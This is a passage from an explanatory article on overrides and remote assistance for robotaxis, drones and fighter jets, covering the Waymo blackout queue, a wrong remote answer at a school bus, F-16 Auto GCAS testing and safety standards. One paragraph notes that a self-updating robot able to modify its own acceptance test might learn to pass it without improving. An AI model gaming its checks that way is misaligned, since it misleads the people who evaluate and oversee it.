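Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Its page also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but 1,593 is the number of stops, an average of 1.9 for each of the 829 cars in the area.

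Waymo replied that not all of the stops were related to dark signals, and that some may have had other causes, such as erratic drivers, congested merges or a stationary vehicle ahead. It added that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. This is a fair objection to blaming the confirmation check for all 1,593 stops, but Waymo published no breakdown, so outsiders can't estimate how many the check caused.

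The city's records are smaller but independent. They contain 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city warns that it doesn't keep these records to evaluate driverless cars, and it believes busy staff left many incidents out.

Waymo cars were still on the streets after the company suspended its service. Cars on their way to a depot presumably still had to cross dark junctions, and Waymo let passengers finish their trips. Its incident manager, Sam Cooper, told a city hearing that the aim was to get riders to their destinations safely, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

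Clearing the cars by hand was slow too, because the surge in requests delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo's chief executive.

Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He argued that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars had problems, which by Waymo's account would have been about an hour earlier than it did. Even a suspension at 5 pm might not have helped the ambulance, which set out 14 minutes later, because the cars would still have been on the road. Stopping at noon would have kept the streets clear, but it would have meant withdrawing cars that, as far as Waymo knew, were working well.

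### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests it received. As an illustration, if 70 agents each take 30 seconds per answer, they can answer 140 requests a minute, and a queue builds up when requests arrive faster than that.

At 100 requests a minute, waits are short. If requests arrive at random, only about one in 200 has to wait at all, and usually for just a second or two. At 160 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait more than two minutes:

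300 / 140 ≈ 2.1 minutes

The backlog remains after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 100 a minute, the agents can clear only 40 more per minute than arrive, so they need another seven and a half minutes to work through the 300 waiting.

The growth eventually slows, but only because more of the fleet is standing still and a waiting car sends no new questions.

A small change in the task can overload the agents just as a surge in requests can. If a dark, crowded junction takes 45 seconds to assess instead of 30, the same agents can answer only 93 requests a minute, so 100 a minute is too many.

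The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck behind a sixth, answering the five first frees none of them. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than the shortage of agents alone would have.

### One cause in every car

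Stopping to ask a human agent at a dark signal is a sensible rule for a single car. The car loses a few seconds, and the agent may notice something the software missed. The rule also works for a fleet, as long as the cars need help at different times.

Suppose a city has 800 cars, each with a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. On average there are eight requests a minute. If the cars' problems are independent, more than 20 requests will arrive in the same minute only about once a week, so a team that can answer 20 a minute would rarely fall behind. But if a blackout means all 800 cars need help at once, the last one waits 40 minutes. The team's records from ordinary days would not reveal this risk, because they contain only independent problems.

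*Saturation* (2025), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, describes the blackout as a case in which a check added for safety created a new way to fail. A company can rent more computers within minutes, but adding trained agents takes longer.

A blackout can also disable the remedies, for example by bringing down the mobile network. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) at first suspected that this had happened in San Francisco. In its filing, Waymo instead blamed the backlog. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't communicate with an assistant in time, but the cars waiting for confirmation in San Francisco stayed where they were, some of them at the junction.

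Smith questions whether a car that waits in this way is as independent as its makers claim. Waymo classifies its system as level 4, which means it must reach a safe stop without relying on a person. Smith argues that level 3 may be the better label for a car that simply pauses in a busy lane where a human driver would not. He wants the definition of the minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that stopping anywhere no longer qualifies.

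A fleet can also fail all at once without any queue. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stopped on elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. China then suspended new robotaxi licences.

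After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo added an alert that goes off when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. Its staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there enough context to ask less often. This should help a great deal, because the agents had been answering essentially the same question repeatedly. But if somebody marks the wrong area, every car there becomes less cautious at the same time. Waymo hasn't disclosed how often its agents told a car not to cross, so nobody outside the company can judge how much safety the old check provided.

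California's new rules mainly address stopped cars getting in people's way, a problem the federal regulator also raised in its July 2026 warning to developers. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of a message from local officials, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

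Companies must now report immobilized cars too, and say whether several stopped at once, but a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. Under that definition, the blackout would have produced roughly 60 reports, which would have omitted the other 1,500 or so stops.

### People who have to take over

An on-board operator can respond without a queue, but has to notice the danger, understand it and act while the vehicle is moving. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over. Drivers took 2.7 s on average to respond to a request, and longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. According to the California State Assembly, a Pony.ai test car crashed in California in October 2021 within 2.5 s of its driving software shutting down.

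Some drivers take over much more slowly than the average suggests. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive on a simulated motorway at 70 mph and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 s, or 6.1 s for drivers busy with another task. The slowest response took almost 26 s, enough time for a car at that speed to travel about 800 m. These drivers had no reason to hurry, so the figures are more useful for deciding how much warning a planned handover needs than for predicting how people react in an emergency.

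People are also poor at watching for rare events. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After half an hour, they were missing noticeably more of the jumps. The Uber operator in Tempe had an even duller task, because her vehicle usually drove without her help.

Making drivers look at the road doesn't fully solve this. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 76 drivers on a track. The car steered and braked reliably for about half an hour, then failed to react to an obstacle in its lane. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they had come to expect the car to avoid it.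 A camera that tracks the operator's gaze, like the one Uber installed after the Tempe crash, would not have raised an alarm.

Operators can also be wrong about what the machine is doing, which researchers call *mode confusion*. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots watched their speed and altitude closely, but they often failed to notice when the autopilot changed mode by itself.

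Such a mistake may have caused the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3°. In the active mode, the same digits meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep.

People outside the vehicle, such as firefighters, also can't easily tell whether a stationary robotaxi has broken down, is waiting for an answer or is about to move. San Francisco's fire crews first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and move the car themselves if both fail. California now requires companies to tell emergency crews how to check whether a car is in autonomous mode.

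Remote assistants avoid long, dull monitoring because they look at a car only when it sends a request for help. But they start without knowing what happened before the request.

### Wrong answers

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

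The car had made the right decision by itself, but the human answer reversed it. Waymo had already changed its software in November to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of the way. That rule had no effect once the car registered that there was no bus with active signals.

The findings are preliminary and don't explain the agent's mistake. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Both seem unlikely, because the agent was in the United States, where Waymo's typical delay is 0.15 s, and the bus stood long enough for four other vehicles to pass before the agent answered.

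All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This protects a car from advice that contradicts something it has clearly detected, such as an instruction to drive into a wall. It offers much less protection in the uncertain situations where the car requests advice.

A better safeguard accounts for the harm each mistake could do. If the agent wrongly says that the signals are active, the car waits a little longer, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. The car could keep waiting after one "Yes" but require two agents to answer "No" before it moves. If each agent wrongly says "No" 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 case in 2,500. The true rate would be higher, because both agents would be looking at the same images and might misread them in the same way.

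Second opinions also take up agents' time. If every question needed two answers, the 70 agents in the earlier example could handle only 70 questions a minute, and an ordinary load of 100 would create a backlog. Requiring a second answer only for questions about school buses would add very little to the queue.

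## Testing and certifying an override

An override may intervene only a few times a year, so months of ordinary operation provide little evidence of whether it works. Engineers can try to prove that it works before the robot moves.

### What NASA's proof covers

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues verify Simplex overrides for drones (unmanned aircraft systems, or UAS) with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof requires limits on what the advanced controller can make the drone do, such as a top speed, but no knowledge of how the controller chooses its actions.

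Let *S* be the safety requirement, *M* the condition that the monitor checks, and *G* a condition that must hold when the backup takes over. To prove that the whole system always satisfies *S*, engineers need three smaller proofs:

1. At the start, *S* holds, and so does either *M* or *G*.
2. If the drone is safe and the advanced controller flies it until the next check, *S* still holds, and so does either *M* or *G*.
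3. From any state in which *G* holds, the backup maintains *S* for as long as it flies.

In one example, a drone flies along a street between tall buildings while another comes straight towards it. The two must stay a distance *D* apart, either along the street or across it. The backup keeps the drone's forward speed and accelerates it sideways at a rate *A*, so it needs √(2*D*/*A*) seconds to move *D* aside. If neither drone flies faster than *V* and the monitor checks every *τ* seconds, the advanced controller may stay in charge only while the gap is larger than

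*D* + 2*V* × (*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*))

With *D* = 10 m, *A* = 5 m/s², *V* = 10 m/s and a check every 0.5 s, the backup must take over at 60 m. Checking every 0.1 s reduces this to 52 m, so engineers can also use the proof to calculate how much a faster sensor would shorten the takeover distance.

The proof assumes that the monitor receives correct positions on time, that the backup moves the drone exactly as its equations describe, and that the oncoming drone flies straight. If both drones swerve towards the same side of the street, they can collide.

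Another example does not account for wind. A fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a round airspace, and when it leaves the inner circle, the backup turns it left until it faces the centre. At 30 m/s, with a turning radius of 60 m and a check every 0.5 s, the proof requires an outer ring 135 m wide. If the aircraft is flying along the inner circle with the centre on its right, the first half-turn takes it 120 m outside that circle. A 10 m/s wind blowing outwards would carry it about 60 m further during the half-turn and push it out of the airspace.

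Slagel and colleagues also prove that the backup can return the drone to a state in which the advanced controller may resume. This result is weaker than the safety proof because it shows only that at least one possible flight reaches such a state.

A theorem prover can't check whether people copy its results correctly. For a drone that follows another, the switching distance printed in the paper gets smaller as the checks become less frequent, which appears to be a mistake. Suppose the follower can be up to 5 m/s faster than the leader, brakes at 5 m/s², and has a monitor that checks every 0.5 s. It could get 2.5 m closer before the next check and another 2.5 m closer while braking, so it needs 5 m on top of the required separation. The printed formula gives 1.9 m. The mistake may be only in the printed text, but an engineer who copied that formula into a drone would have an unsafe override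 that appeared to be proven safe.

Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a *contract* for each learned component that states such assumptions, including those about sensor quality, delays and operating conditions. Testers can then try to violate each assumption, and a monitor can check some of them during operation.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

Auto GCAS, the system that saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, has one of the longest public records of any override. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a controllable aircraft is flown into the ground. These crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Burns, whose team worked on the problem, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that earlier safety systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. The team concluded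 that a new system had to take control by itself and be "nuisance free".

Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides from 2009, explains how it works:

1. The software scans a digital terrain map ahead of the aircraft and reduces it to a profile of the highest ground at each distance.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at five times the force of gravity and a climb.
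3. It compares the path with the profile, allowing for errors in both.
4. It takes control at the last moment at which the recovery would still clear the ground.

The system acts so late because preventing collisions ranks last among its three requirements. The first is to do no harm, so it must check its data before acting and may manoeuvre only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. The second is not to interfere, so it must not interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

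Testers measured how late a recovery began by its *available reaction time*, which is how much longer it could have waited and still succeeded. A fixed margin in metres would not suit every dive, because at 250 m/s an aircraft loses 265 m of height in 1.5 s in a 45° dive but only 33 m in a 5° dive. A margin of 265 m would cause constant pull-ups during low flight.

The test pilots dived at a real mountain. The team simulated every run beforehand and started with at least 4 s available to react. For some runs, the team then cut this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 s, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. If the control room called "abort", the pilot triggered a recovery by hand.

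Whether a pull-up is a nuisance depends partly on whether the pilot had the situation under control, so the tests needed pilots' judgements as well as instrument readings. Pilots rated the recoveries, and testers used separate groups of flights, some with planned manoeuvres and some without, to look for needless ones. On the last test flight, they checked for needless recoveries at low level between Edwards Air Force Base, Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. The 2010 project included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers later adjusted the predicted paths and height margins to increase protection and reduce nuisances, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

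Such careful testing takes time, and preventable crashes can happen during the delay. By Skoog's count, the system could have prevented seven crashes and five deaths between the start of the project and 2009.

### Lives saved and a crash in Taiwan

The head of Lockheed Martin Israel credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* (JNS). The U.S. Air Force also credits it with saving three F-22s and their pilots, in 2016, 2020 and 2021, according to *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (The Aviationist, 2022).

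The F-16 count was already 12 saves in April 2022, so the public figure may be out of date. It also can't give a success rate, because the published counts include only saves, not crashes of equipped aircraft into the ground.

Auto GCAS might not have prevented the crash of a Taiwanese F-16V that disappeared off the island's east coast during a night flight on 6 January 2026. The pilot, Hsin Po-yi, had reported a mission computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude from him, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have the system, because it is hard to fit to Taiwan's older F-16s, which have analogue flight controls.

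In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. The system uses data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. Taiwan's government watchdog later agreed that the system would not have directly addressed a navigation failure, but still urged the air force to install it faster, according to Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash*. That recommendation makes sense because pilots also lose consciousness in working aircraft. A month before the crash, another Taiwanese F-16V fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before radio calls from a second pilot woke its pilot.

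If Huang is right, one broken computer could have cut off information that both the pilot and the override needed. Testers should therefore look for components that the override shares with the system it protects.

The F-16's record is weak evidence that an override will work on an exploring robot, because the F-16's system uses a terrain map made in advance, and a drone in an unmapped building has none.

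### Fault injection and searches for failures

In *fault injection*, testers deliberately break part of the system and check whether the override can handle the fault. Several experiments described earlier put the faults in the advanced controller. The Taiwanese crash is a reason to break the override's own parts too, for example by freezing a sensor reading, delaying a message or weakening the brakes.

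Testing one fault at a time isn't enough. Suppose a cart's override starts an emergency stop 2.1 m from a wall, at 2 m/s:

| Fault | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 m | stops 0.50 m away |
| Reaction takes 0.5 s instead of 0.3 s | 2.00 m | stops 0.10 m away |
| Brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² | 1.93 m | stops 0.17 m away |
| Both | 2.33 m | hits the wall at 0.8 m/s |

The cart passes the test for each fault alone but fails when both faults occur together. With 20 possible faults, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, not counting variations in severity and timing.

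A search in simulation can find bad combinations without trying every combination. The software scores each run, for instance by the smallest gap between the cart and the wall, then changes the conditions to shrink that gap. For more complicated requirements, it can use the robustness score of signal temporal logic. In 2015, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied a related method, *adaptive stress testing*, to a new collision-avoidance system for airliners. A learning program searched for the most likely disturbances that led to a near collision, earning more reward the likelier they were.

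Finding a failure proves that the override needs work, but a search can't measure how often that failure happens. If the slow reaction occurs in 1% of stops and weak brakes in 2%, and the two are independent, they coincide in one stop in 5,000. If a cold warehouse causes both, they may coincide in one in 100.

Testing the neural network alone cannot replace testing the whole machine. Zheng and colleagues warn that three measures give limited evidence about the machine's safety: the network's accuracy, the variety of its test inputs and the share of its artificial neurons that the tests activate.

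### How little a clean record proves

If an override fails with probability *p* each time it intervenes, and the interventions are independent, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An override that fails in 0.3% of interventions has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 interventions without a failure. An override with no failures in 1,000 interventions could therefore have a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that needs 10,000 interventions a year could expect up to 30 failures. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* interventions without a failure is 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 interventions without a failure.

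The F-16's 12 saves are a much smaller sample. Even if the system had never failed in a real emergency, 12 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The thousands of test recoveries provide more data, but the crews in those tests were alert and had planned their dives.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same. An update can undermine earlier test evidence even if it doesn't change the override, as when new prediction software exposed a mistake in how Waymo's cars ranked their school-bus rules. Repeating every test after every update may be impractical, but engineers can at least rerun the recorded interventions and the failures that earlier searches found.

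Zhou and colleagues argue that robots that update themselves also need an independent evaluator, which should test them on tasks they can't read, train on or change. If a robot could modify its own acceptance test, it might learn to pass the test without getting better. When the evaluator adds new tasks, it must either retest earlier versions of the robot or compare all versions on a fixed set of tasks.

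### Measures worth reporting

A robot that never moves will have a perfect collision record, so a report on an override needs several figures:

| Measure | How to count it | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | share of all dangers in which the override acted too late or not at all | dangers that the monitor never logged |
| Nuisance overrides | needless interventions per hour | people switching the override off |
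| Time in exploratory mode | share of working time spent exploring | a robot that stays safe by avoiding its job |
| Recovery success | share of interventions after which the robot is safe and can resume | robots stuck until somebody fetches them |
| Harm to bystanders | injuries, near misses and minutes of obstruction, including after the robot has stopped | risk that the override transfers to other people |

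Missed dangers and needless interventions are hard to count. A monitor's log can't contain the dangers it didn't detect, so engineers need a separate record, such as video that people review later. To decide whether an intervention was needless, they have to estimate what would have happened without it. The F-16 testers could ask the pilot, while a robot company can replay the event in simulation with the override switched off.

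Waymo's crash comparison shows why the last measure matters. According to Fortune, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. This is strong evidence that the cars crash less. The comparison would include a crash in which another driver hit a stopped Waymo, but not the delay to an ambulance held up by a stationary Waymo during the San Francisco blackout.

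A crash rate per mile is a poor measure of the harm from stopped cars, because they add no miles and rarely hit anything. On the day of the blackout, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, which adds up to at least 53 hours. Companies could report how many minutes their cars block a lane and, separately, how many minutes they delay emergency crews. Human drivers block ambulances too, so the same figures for them would be needed to calculate how much of the benefit from fewer crashes the obstruction cancels.

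### What current rules require

ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard written specifically for runtime assurance. Its 2021 edition covers aircraft functions too complex to verify in the usual way. The developer surrounds such a function with a monitor, a switch and a backup, and must show that these trusted parts are reliable enough for the danger involved. The standard can therefore accommodate a learned controller, but it doesn't prescribe how to train one or how well it must fly. A poor controller could be kept safe this way and still trigger the backup every few minutes. A report on using Auto GCAS in light aircraft, sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends that regulators limit the rate of nuisance activations as well as unsafe behaviour.

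For industrial robots, **ISO 10218** (2025) sets requirements for individual safety functions, such as the protective stop and the separation distance. Each function must reach a *performance level*, a grade for reliability. Level d, a common requirement for robot arms, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard has no specific requirements for learned controllers. A neural network may plan an arm's movements as long as a conventional safety function can stop the arm. Certification is harder when a network also has to detect people, because the failure rate mainly concerns faulty hardware, and a fault-free camera and computer can still mistake a crouching worker for a box.

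**UL 4600**, a voluntary standard for driverless vehicles and similar machines, requires a *safety case*, a written argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It explicitly covers machine learning and calls for developers to justify their training data and tests, and to track measurements that would reveal a false claim once the vehicle is in service. For example, if a company had claimed that its cars never block an emergency vehicle for more than two minutes, the blackout would have disproved it. But the standard doesn't set a passing score for a trained driving system or prescribe a road test. Two companies could choose very different limits for the same risk, and an independent assessor would have to judge whether each argument is sound.

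The EU Machinery Regulation is binding law, and its corrected text applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. A learned controller that only drives the robot doesn't need this assessment if a conventional override keeps people safe. The wording is less clear about a network that performs a safety function but stops learning before the robot is sold.

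The regulation also requires the control system to keep a self-evolving, autonomous machine within its defined task and movement space. This requirement is easy to apply to an arm bolted to the floor. But the manufacturer of a robot sent to map an unknown building would have to define the permitted space before anyone knows what is in it, perhaps as a single floor with the stairwells closed off.
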